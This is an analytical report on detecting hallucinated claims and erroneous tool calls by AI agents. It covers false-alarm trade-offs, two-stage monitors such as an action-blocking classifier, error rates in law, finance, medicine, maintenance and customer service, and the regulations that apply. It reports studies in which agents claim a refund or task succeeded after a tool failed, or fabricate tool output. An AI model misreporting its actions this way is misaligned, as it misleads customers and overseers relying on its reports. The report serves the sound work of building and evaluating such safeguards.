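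Doctors follow warnings more often when they are harder to override, but false alarms then become more serious. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a warning that almost completely blocked prescriptions combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic. Doctors responded as intended to 57.2% of these warnings, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because the warning had delayed a drug that four patients needed, although none came to harm. A strict block seems safer when exceptions are rarely urgent. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* mentions a hospital system that required doctors to phone the laboratory before repeating a test, which they did after only 3% of the warnings.

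These override rates don't carry over directly to tool calls. A doctor who overrides a warning is defending their own decision and often knows something about the patient that the software doesn't. A user confirming an agent's call is checking the model's decision, perhaps in a field they know little about. The risk that people overlook real warnings among many false ones probably does carry over, since Anthropic's study found something similar with an agent. This risk applies to human reviewers as well as users, but not to an automatic retry, where the danger is that the retry spoils the task.

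### Recall first or few false blocks

Noël argues that a missed hallucination in a safety-critical application costs far more than a false alarm, so a detector should put recall first. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh instead emphasise recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, for deployments where avoiding false blocks matters most. The disagreement is mainly about what happens after an alarm, and the Latent Critic's own results can illustrate both positions. With 1,000 payments, a 5% base rate and the costs above, the net gains would be:

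| False-positive rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Gain if users confirm | Gain if the software cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 10 | $770 | $584 |
| 5% | 38 | 48 | $1,491 | $560 |
| 10% | 49 | 95 | $1,906 | $44 |
| 20% | 49 | 190 | $1,886 | −$1,838 |

Noël's priority is right for confirmation prompts if users read them. It is also right for human review, one of the responses Noël has in mind, if the reviewer has enough time. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh are right about cancellation, which is close to what happened when their agent could not recover from a block.

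The best setting also depends on the size of the loss. If a wrong payment cost more than about $88, the 10% setting would be better than the two stricter ones even for cancellations. Noël's argument therefore also applies to blocking when an error is dangerous enough. But it does not justify every setting with high recall. Noël's smoothness feature flags about 900 of every 1,000 calls, which would exhaust reviewers' attention.

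### Two stages

An operator can also get high recall from a cheap detector and have a second, more careful one check its alarms. Suppose that the first stage has a recall of R = 0.95 and a false-positive rate of F = 0.30, and the second has R = 0.90 and F = 0.05. Among 20,000 calls with a base rate of 5%, there are 1,000 wrong calls and 19,000 correct ones:

| | Wrong calls flagged | Correct calls flagged | Precision | Recall |
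|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 950 | 5,700 | 14% | 95% |
| After the second stage | 855 | 285 | 75% | 86% |

The second stage checks only 6,650 calls, a third of the total, so using a slow judge is more practical. Calls that the first stage doesn't flag don't have to wait for the judge. Recall falls because the software acts only when both stages raise an alarm.

This calculation assumes that the stages make mistakes independently, so the second stage flags 5% of the correct calls it receives from the first, the same share as among all correct calls. In practice, the correct calls it receives are the ones that look suspicious. If the second stage flagged 10% of those, there would be 570 false alarms and precision would be 60%.

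In the worst case, all 950 correct calls that the second stage would flag are among the 5,700 that the first stage flags. Precision would then be at most 49%, which is what the second stage would achieve alone. The first stage would save computation but remove no false alarms. Recall depends less on overlap. It would be 90% if the second stage also missed every error that the first stage missed, and 85% if the two stages missed entirely different errors.

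Stages that use different evidence should make fewer of the same mistakes. A provenance check followed by a judge is probably better than two judges that read the same text. But different detectors can still share a weakness. For example, token entropy and sampling agreement both tend to miss a confidently invented date.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a two-stage check on real tool calls. The check looks for actions the user did not authorise, including some based on guessed arguments. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the check should block the call. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage uses the same model and almost the same prompt, but reasons before it answers.

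On 10,000 calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the full check blocked 0.4%. But the full check also missed more of the harmful actions, 17% compared with 6.6% for the first stage. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

These rates imply that the second stage upheld about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and 89% of its true ones, much like the second stage in the example. But Anthropic measured the two stages together, so its figures include the effect of any mistakes they share. Since both stages use the same model, the second would probably have scored better in a separate test on ordinary calls. An operator should therefore measure the second stage on calls the first has flagged.

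If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the first stage alone would have a precision of about 1%, and the full check about 17%. Even 17% would be too low if a block ended the task. But in auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another approach, so it usually needs one retry after a false alarm. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to the user.

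## How error rates, evidence and costs differ between fields of use

A hospital, a law firm and a factory can't use the same alarm threshold. Each has to know how often its agent errs, which records could expose an error, and the consequences of missed errors and false alarms. Published error rates range from under 1% to 99%, but much of that variation comes from how researchers chose their test cases and what they counted. The available evidence also differs between fields. Code can look up a court case or compare an account balance, but it takes judgement to notice that a clinical summary leaves out something important.

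### One test in five fields

Soni's ToolFailBench gives the same models similar tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each field has 200 tasks, 150 of which need a tool. In those 150, a simulated tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, such as an unexpected share price, so that answers from memory can be identified. The benchmark counts skipped calls, needless calls, ignored results (the model calls the tool but doesn't use what it returned) and fabricated output (the model adds details, such as a date or a status, that the tool did not return).

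A rule-based program and two model judges each label every response, and the majority label is used. The best model, Grok-4.3, used tools correctly in 86.3% of the tasks that needed one. Most failures were skipped calls. Excluding the two Llama models that called tools almost indiscriminately, the others ignored the tool's result in 0.7% to 5.5% of tasks and fabricated output in at most 2.4%.

How often models ignore tool results seems to differ a lot by field, with a median rate of 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices and market values compete with the tool's figures. However, these two rates come from the rule-based program alone, which looks for the expected value in the answer and can miss it when the model writes it differently. By majority label, the same 17 models ignored results in only 2.9% of tasks on average across all five fields. The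 three raters also agreed least in finance, with a kappa of 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.78 in real estate. Part of the gap between finance and cybersecurity is therefore probably due to formatting.

### Law: finding a case and judging what it says

*LexAgentHallu* tests 18 agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. It distinguishes 19 kinds of error about the law, such as invented statutes and wrong deadlines, and 8 kinds in the agent's procedure, such as misread tool results. A model judge compares each run with a checklist that legal experts have reviewed. Even the best agent made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs. On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the runs that ended correctly still contained an error about the law.

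The 89% figure is a poor base rate for a law firm, partly because the researchers kept only those fixed-answer questions that six models had got wrong in all four attempts. A run also counts as hallucinated if it fails any one of up to 27 checks, so the rate per run is a poor guide to how many individual statements are wrong. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of checks, it would flag 42% of flawless runs that had 27 checks. Judge mistakes probably don't explain most of the errors, though, because the agents failed 26% to 36% of the applicable checks about the law.

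Citations give a more useful estimate of error rates in legal work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked whether each cited case existed under the given name. The share of citations that failed this check fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1.

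They also tested agents as detectors. Their dataset has 1,000 excerpts from legal briefs, half of them with inserted errors, and 300 model-written statements of what a court decided, most of them wrong. About 25% of the citations in the dataset were wrong. The last column converts the results to the base rate measured for GPT-5.1:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Precision if 6.6% of citations are wrong |
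|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76% | 63% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 84% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 67% | 4% |

GPT-5 would raise about seven alarms for every real error. This conversion is rough, because the test counted flagged passages and included subtler errors than the 6.6% figure covers.

All three agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Nearly every model tested found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Gaps in the database also cause false alarms. Of 132 correct citations that CourtListener did not contain, Gemini flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%. The software should therefore search elsewhere after a failed lookup before labeling a case as invented.

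A cited case can exist and still not support the argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can recognize this problem and found recall of only 37% to 61% on hard examples. A model judge can read the opinion and point out doubtful passages, but a lawyer should decide whether the case supports the argument.

Before a court filing, high recall is worth some extra false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and courts have responded with increasingly severe sanctions. A false alarm usually takes a few minutes to check. Checking can cost more for people who represent themselves, since commercial databases may charge up to $100 per query.

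### Finance: exact figures and unsourced claims

*AgenticFinBench* (2026) has 18 agents answer 230 financial questions taken from real requests. Its audit checks claims against the agent's log, then against outside evidence, and counts a claim as hallucinated only if the log does not support it and outside evidence refutes it. Depending on the agent, 0.03% to 2.4% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

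A detector that flagged every claim without support in the log would raise many more alarms. Outside evidence confirmed 43% to 91% of these claims. Whether an alarm on a true but unsupported claim counts as false depends on the use. An investor who only wants the right figure would find it a nuisance, while a firm that has to document its sources would want it.

The software around the model also affects how many such claims it makes. In a comparison of three models in three software set-ups, the set-up explained 28.6% of the variation in true but unsupported claims, while the model explained only 8.8%. An operator should therefore measure the base rate again after changing the software, as well as after switching models. Errors in tool calls are a separate problem, and small models can make many of them. In Noël's test, Llama 3.1 8B got 61.3% of its finance calls wrong.

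Detectors for financial answers have done well on artificial errors. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) reports 81% precision and 93% recall on 200 answers, half of which the researchers had altered by changing numbers, swapping names, reversing claims or inventing facts. These figures imply a false-positive rate of 22%, so precision would fall to about 18% if only 5% of answers were wrong.

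*FinGround* (2026) checks answers claim by claim and reconstructs the formulas behind calculated figures. Its F1 was 95.6% for claims about the attributes of a company or other entity, but 88.1% for numerical claims, the hardest type for this detector. If the correct value is available, ordinary code can check numerical claims more easily than any other type.

Financial research often lacks a known correct answer to check a model's output against. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) inserts 346 wrong figures into answers about company filings and compares a GPT-4o judge with a program that matches numbers against the correct answers. It treats the program as a theoretical ceiling because a deployed system would not have those answers. By contrast, when a bank's own agent reports an account balance, code can compare the figure exactly with a single database field. An explanation of why a company's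 profits fell has no such field, so a judge or an analyst has to check it.

### Industrial maintenance: what the log shows

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) presents Trajel, a dataset of 225 runs in which AI agents retrieve sensor data, look for anomalies and write work orders. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the runs, and the rates for the six models ranged from 52% to 81%.

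In one run, the user asked about anomalies in a chiller's water flow. The anomaly detector returned nothing, but the agent reported anomalies. A rule that stops the agent when a required result is empty would catch this error. Another rule could check that the agent retrieved the sensor data before analysing it.

A model judge achieved 79.7% precision and 92.2% recall on whole runs, but it also flagged 36 of the 71 correct runs, a false-positive rate of 51%. If 5% of runs contained errors, its precision would be about 9%. Reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes per run, so checking the alarms from 1,000 runs at that error rate would take about 88 hours and find 46 errors. The judge's prompt also included the expected answer, which a deployed detector would not have.

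The judge caught 82% of procedural errors, such as skipped steps, but only 18% of references to things that did not appear earlier in the run. A provenance check can find many such references.

Three trained classifiers did poorly, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.69. Badave and colleagues recommend monitoring simple quality flags while the agent runs, because a flag for clear and justified reasoning had an AUROC of 0.908. But the evaluation framework sets these flags only after a run ends, which is too late to stop an action. The high AUROC is also unsurprising, because judging that an agent's reasoning lacks justification is very similar to judging that it hallucinated.

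A missed error could leave a failing machine in service or send a crew to repair a healthy one. A false alarm takes about ten minutes to review, but does much more harm if it delays an urgent repair.

### Customer service: claims about completed actions

A customer who reads that a refund has gone through will stop asking for it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, tested how often models report success after a tool has failed. Their 100 tasks are general, but the error is the same. Across six models and 3,600 responses, the rate of false success was:

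| Instructions to the model | False success after a tool failure |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 22.8% |
| Be open about failures | 9.3% |
| Follow a structured "evidence contract" | 0.8% |

These rates apply only after a required tool fails. If that happened in 2% of conversations, the baseline rate would mean one false report in about 220 conversations, and the lowest rate one in about 6,000. At the lowest rate, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision below 2% even if it caught every false report. Better instructions could therefore make a statistical detector unnecessary for this error. A log check would still be worthwhile, since code can look for the refund's transaction number at almost no cost.

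Learned detectors have trouble with conversational replies. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested several on a chatbot for legal questions. LettuceDetect caught 97% of the hallucinations, but its precision was 31%. It often flagged suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, which are also common in customer service. The paper's own detector filters these out in several stages, and with GPT-4o-mini it caught 94% of the hallucinations with 54% precision.

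The harm from an error varies within a single conversation. A wrong delivery estimate may require an apology, while a false refund confirmation could make the company pay the refund and lose the customer. A false alarm typically means a slower reply or a transfer to a human agent, and companies can calculate the cost of either from their own records.

### Medicine: omissions, outdated guidelines and the wrong patient

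Hallucinated sentences can be rare in clinical summaries. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences, found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and classed 44% of the hallucinations as critical. Other tasks have much higher rates. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a hallucination rate of 33.6% for single models that recommended stroke treatment, and 20.6% for a system of several agents.

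CuraView compares each sentence of a hospital discharge summary with the patient's record. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, it caught 90.9% of the contradictions with 76.5% precision. An AI agent generated the errors for this test, so precision would probably be lower at a natural error rate of 1.47%. All seven of its error types concern statements in the summary, so it can't find omissions.

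In clinical summaries, omissions may be a bigger problem than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucination changed a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe". Code can catch this change if the record stores severity in its own field. A model judge could flag possible omissions, but a clinician has to decide whether something like an old allergy test belongs in the summary, because that depends on what the next doctor will need. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a low potential for harm on average.

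Clinical guidelines are an authoritative source for medical advice, but checking claims against them is hard. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions and GPT-4.1-mini compare each claim with European heart guidelines. They audited all 606 alarms the checker raised and found that 47% were real errors and 39% were the checker's mistakes. In the rest, the claim was correct according to another source or followed a different version of the guidelines.

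The checker's precision was low mostly because few claims were wrong. An expert also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, and the estimated error rate for accepted claims was 3.2%. Together with the audit, this implies that about 5% of all claims were wrong and that the checker flagged only about 2% of the correct ones. Because correct claims were so much more common, more than half of the checker's alarms were still false.

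Some false alarms led to errors because the system automatically rewrote every flagged claim. Of 75 distinct claims flagged by mistake, 15 were wrong after rewriting. Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure includes only errors the checker still flagged. The first drafts had about seven accepted claims each. If 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about a fifth of the answers contain an error the checker missed.

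Agents that can change a patient's record need different checks. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated health records and deliberately made the tools fail. A tool might return another patient's data, give an outdated result, or time out after saving an entry. The agents failed 32% to 68% of the time on tasks they could complete when the tools worked.

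MedGuard uses code to check the patient, source and status of each result. After a timeout, it compares the record before and after the call to see whether the entry exists. In 60 cases where the tool had saved the entry before timing out, plain retries by Qwen3-8B created 51 duplicates, while MedGuard created none.

The same guard can also be expensive. On a further set of tasks, it affected two models very differently:

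| Model | Successful tasks, out of 732 | Unsafe changes, out of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B without the guard | 519 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with the guard | 726 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B without the guard | 481 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the guard | 297 | 0 |

For Qwen, the guard prevented 12 unsafe changes but lost 184 successful tasks, about 15 for each unsafe change prevented. Zhan and colleagues found that the guard had replaced detailed error messages with generic ones, so the model kept repeating invalid requests. The Latent Critic's generic blocks caused a similar problem.

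### The fields side by side

The costs in this table are rough judgements, since few of the studies measured them. The error rates use different units, so they should not be ranked against each other.

| Field | Errors found | Record to check against | Missed error | False alarm | Suitable first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1–7% of citations by GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | Court databases, often incomplete | Sanctions or a lost argument | Minutes, or up to $100 per lookup | Citation lookup, then a judge for meaning |
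| Finance | 0.03–2.4% of claims | Account data and company filings | Lost money | Delayed payment or an analyst's time | Exact comparison and recalculation |
| Industrial maintenance | 52–81% of runs | Sensor data and the agent's log | Equipment failure or a needless repair | 8–12 minutes of review | Rules for empty results and required steps |
| Customer service | 23% of replies after a tool failure | Order and account systems | A broken promise | Transfer to a colleague | Log check for each claimed action |
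| Medicine | 1.5% of summary sentences; about 5% of guideline claims | Patient record and current guidelines | Harm to a patient | Interruption or delayed treatment | Code for patient and dose; a judge and a clinician for omissions |

### Two settings in one hospital

One field can need more than one threshold, because the costs depend on what the agent is about to do. The data of Masimov and colleagues show how the same detector can serve two purposes. They ran the checker with four ways of searching the guidelines, and at least one of these flagged 160 distinct claims, 59 of which were real errors. A hospital could require several of the searches to agree before raising an alarm:

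| Searches that must flag the claim | Alarms | Real errors | Precision | Recall among the 59 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 160 | 59 | 37% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 110 | 46 | 42% | 78% |
| At least 3 | 75 | 38 | 51% | 64% |
| All 4 | 55 | 31 | 56% | 53% |

True recall is lower than shown in every row, because the 59 errors include only those that at least one search found. The counts also combine three runs of each search, and a single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 errors.

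Suppose first that the agent drafts a background note and each alarm interrupts a doctor. If a false alarm does as much harm as a true one prevents, the break-even precision is 50%. Only the claims that all four searches flagged were wrong often enough to meet this standard. Of the claims that one, two or three searches flagged, between 23% and 35% were wrong. Requiring all four searches to agree also matters because clinicians already override most warnings about drug combinations.

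Suppose the agent is about to order a drug, and a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The break-even precision falls to about 5%, so a pharmacist should check all 160 claims before the order goes through. If a missed error is more than about 30 times as bad, the pharmacist should check every claim, including the accepted ones, because their 3.2% error rate is then also above break-even.

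A hospital choosing a detector needs to know its precision at several levels of recall. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports these figures for detectors used in medical question answering. Precision fell as recall rose from 50% to 90%, but for two medical models it was still about 74% at 90% recall. These figures depend on the base rate of hallucinations in the test, and the detectors did not transfer well even within medicine. For PMC-LLaMA, detection scores were 0.59 to 0.78 on the kind of questions used to train the detectors and 0.41 to 0.57 on other medical questions.

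Law firms could use two settings as well. While a lawyer is drafting, the software might interrupt only for a citation missing from several databases. Before the brief goes to court, it could list every citation it has not confirmed, including real cases that a free database lacks.

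## What laws, supervisors and assurance schemes ask for

A hospital, bank or law firm may have to show an outsider how it checked its agent, so it can't choose a detector on cost and accuracy alone. As of December 2026, the texts below regulate what a company tests, what it records and who reviews the results. None of them sets a minimum precision or recall for hallucination detectors, but these rules still favour some detectors over others.

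The texts differ in legal force:

- The EU AI Act and US medical-device law are binding.
- Guidance from financial supervisors is not law, but their examiners work from it.
- Professional and court rules bind lawyers, and judges punish violations.
- Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's accuracy rules cover only high-risk systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including credit scoring of individuals, recruitment, and legal research on behalf of a court. An agent that books flights or drafts briefs for a private law firm would usually fall outside the list. A second group of high-risk systems is AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices.

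Four articles bear on detection:

- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that the company can trace risks and monitor operation. It prescribes specific log fields only for remote biometric identification.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it.
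- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider has to declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use.
- Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign competent people to oversight and, in most cases, to keep the logs for at least six months.

The Act therefore makes the provider publish a number but lets it choose the metric, so it can choose a flattering one. In the payment example, 88% of the detector's alarms were false, yet its weighted precision was about 95%, and a provider could truthfully declare the 95%. A buyer should ask for recall, the false-positive rate and the share of errors in the test data. Article 14 also gives precision some legal weight, because reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop examining them.

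None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. That date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all four articles. The date for high-risk AI embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Omnibus did not postpone every transparency duty. For example, the delay does not cover systems that interact directly with people, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The duty for those systems is to tell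 people that they are dealing with AI, and it does not concern accuracy.

Danish Standards gives the lack of finished technical standards as one reason for the delay. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been drafting standards on accuracy, logging and human oversight. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. A standard could then narrow the choice of metrics much more than Article 15 does. A lender that buys a detector now will probably still be using it in December 2027, so it should at least make sure the detector logs its scores, thresholds and versions.

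### Medical software in the United States

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in non-binding guidance, which it revised in January 2026.

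The condition about independent review favours detectors that point to evidence. If a detector flags a dose in a summary and shows the matching line of the patient's record, a doctor can check it in seconds, whereas a probe's score of 0.83 alone provides no evidence to check. No detector can make an agent exempt if the agent orders the drug itself or advises patients directly, because no professional then reviews the recommendation before it affects the patient.

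If the software counts as a device, the manufacturer usually has to give the FDA evidence of its performance before selling it. The FDA's general guidance on AI sets no minimum precision or recall. The manufacturer proposes measures that suit the intended use and supports them with test data.

Changes to the software can require a new submission. To avoid this, a manufacturer can agree on a predetermined change control plan with the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests that each must pass and the risks. A supplier that expects to retrain a probe regularly could include this in the plan. The manufacturer would then be committed to the plan's acceptance figures, even though it proposed them.

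### Banks: rules for the detector but not for the agent

For 15 years, US banks followed SR 11-7, a supervisory letter on model risk. It called for validation by people independent of a model's developers, and it also covered models bought from vendors. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists three other documents the agencies withdrew at the same time, including guidance on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not set enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

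The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", in the agencies' words as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance still covers other AI models. It also excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules, according to My Daily Executive's blog post *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026).

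This has an odd consequence for a bank that wants to check a payment agent. On a plain reading, the position would be:

| Part of the system | Within SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| The agent | No, it is generative and agentic |
| Code that compares the account number with the user's message | No, it follows a fixed rule |
| A probe or a small trained classifier | Probably yes |
| A language model used as a judge | Probably not, it is generative |
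| Token entropy with a fixed threshold | Unclear |

The guidance may therefore cover a small classifier that checks the agent, but not the agent itself or a much larger judge that does the same checking. A bank could avoid some validation work by choosing the judge, but that would be a poor reason to choose it, since the prompted judges flagged about a third of the correct answers on ToolHACE. The agencies may also extend the guidance to these systems. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (July 2026) describes a planned request for information on generative and agentic AI.

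This guidance excludes AI agents, but banks that use them must still operate safely and soundly, and examiners can criticise a bank that lets an unchecked agent move money. A cautious bank would probably validate every type of detector in the same way, and do more validation where a missed error could cause more harm.

### Brokers and international financial guidance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US securities brokers. Its annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, has a separate section on generative AI and discusses the risks of agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Those risks include hallucination, as Dewan notes in *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats*, as well as agents acting beyond what the user intended or disclosing sensitive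 data. Deschamps Marquis's *FINRA's 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices* adds that the report encourages firms to develop supervision specifically for agents.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report creates no new rules but indicates what examiners will look at that year, according to GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk*. Brokers were already bound by FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires each of them to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, whatever technology they use. The practices in the report include logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version used, and having people review outputs. Recording the version lets a broker calculate a hallucination detector's precision separately for each version and notice when an update changes it.

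International guidance covers thresholds in more detail. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes non-binding practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The board published its final guidance, with 12 sound practices, in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

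According to the consultation report, firms specify which results are acceptable, which call for investigation and which indicate a serious problem. They should preferably do this before seeing any outputs. For example, a bank could decide to keep a detector running while its precision is above 40%, investigate between 20% and 40%, and withdraw it below 20%. These figures are illustrative, as the report gives none. Setting thresholds in advance would prevent a common fault in published tests, where researchers appear to have chosen a detector's settings after seeing which ones scored best.

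In one of the report's case studies, a large bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently beat the existing method. The training data also differed from the data the model would receive in use. The bank postponed the model and kept the existing method. A bank that finds its probe no better than token entropy on its own calls should likewise postpone the probe and keep token entropy.

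The report also notes that there may be no verified correct answer to test generative AI against, and suggests using subject-matter experts as evaluators. In one example, a financial firm uses a language model to summarise prospectuses. Employees compare the summaries with the source documents to find hallucinations, and experts test the model on technical topics. The firm also repeats the same query hours or days apart to see whether the answers stay similar. It then keeps the system but requires a person to review every output before it is shared within the firm. Because every output is reviewed, such a firm doesn't need a detector to decide what to review, though it could use one to show the reviewer where to look first.

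For agents that execute transactions, the report suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, which is consistent with the argument for lower alarm thresholds on larger payments. It also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve what an agent recommends. A bank could test these reviewers by adding a few known errors to the review queue and counting how many they reject.

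### Lawyers have to check the citations themselves

US lawyers' duties come from state professional rules and court rules. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A citation to an invented case almost always violates this rule.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how the rules of professional conduct apply to lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory, though courts and state bars often follow the association's views. It sets no accuracy figure, and the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. Before filing anything in court, lawyers have to review the AI's output, including the citations, and correct any errors.

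The opinion allows less checking for some other work. If a lawyer has read a sample of contracts, compared them with a tool's summaries and found the summaries accurate, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read every remaining contract. Few official texts let measured accuracy replace some human review in this way. This gives a law firm a practical reason to build a calibration sample from its own documents, although the opinion does not specify how large the sample should be.

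Courts have been stricter about citations. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over cases that ChatGPT had invented. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama decided in *Johnson v. Dunn* that a fine would not be enough, and instead publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

Two months later, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* because 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court wrote that the lawyer responsible for a filing must personally read and verify every citation in it. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

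If lawyers have to read every cited case, a detector cannot save them this work. It is still useful as a second check on tired or careless readers, and for checking an opponent's brief. For both, a citation lookup that links to the opinion is better than a score alone, because the lawyer needs the opinion anyway. A closed commercial product is less of a problem for lawyers than for banks, since a lawyer can verify each result without knowing how the product works.

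### Voluntary standards on measurement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile on generative AI in July 2024. It uses the term confabulation for confidently stated but false content, and also for outputs that diverge from the prompt or contradict earlier statements. A guessed flight date in a tool call could count as diverging from the prompt, but the definition covers generated content in general and does not mention tool arguments.

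NIST's profile suggests that organisations verify sources and citations before and after deployment, and avoid judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also suggests setting minimum performance thresholds as part of deciding whether to deploy, but does not supply them. The advice about narrow tests is relevant to detectors, since probes trained on one public dataset did much worse on another.

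The international standard ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, sets out how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, with metrics such as precision, recall and F1. Hallucination detectors are such classifiers, so the method applies directly to them. The standard also covers leakage between training and test data, which may be a problem in several published tests of detectors. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. Certification shows that a company has a process for managing AI, but not that its detector finds errors. Neither standard sets a minimum figure for detector performance.

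### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It is the only text here with separate requirements for hallucinations and tool calls. AIUC attached the July 2026 version to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation*, its comments on the Financial Stability Board's report. The relevant requirements are:

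| Requirement | What the company has to do | Examples in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| D001 | Prevent hallucinated outputs | Fact-checking, flags for low confidence, citations |
| D002 | Have outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months | A record of scope, results and fixes |
| D003 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | A list of approved functions, parameter checks, transaction caps |
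| D004 | Have outside experts test tool calls at least every three months | A record of scope, results and fixes |
| E004 | Approve important system changes | A change of 10% in test performance |
| E015 | Keep logs of the system's activity | Inputs, processing steps and outputs |

myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of D002 on a compliance site, marks the requirement as mandatory. The company has to produce a report that covers the kinds of risk tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for fixes. Neither D002 nor D004 sets a pass mark. AIUC's own example of a tool-call test records acceptance criteria, but a financial institution decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

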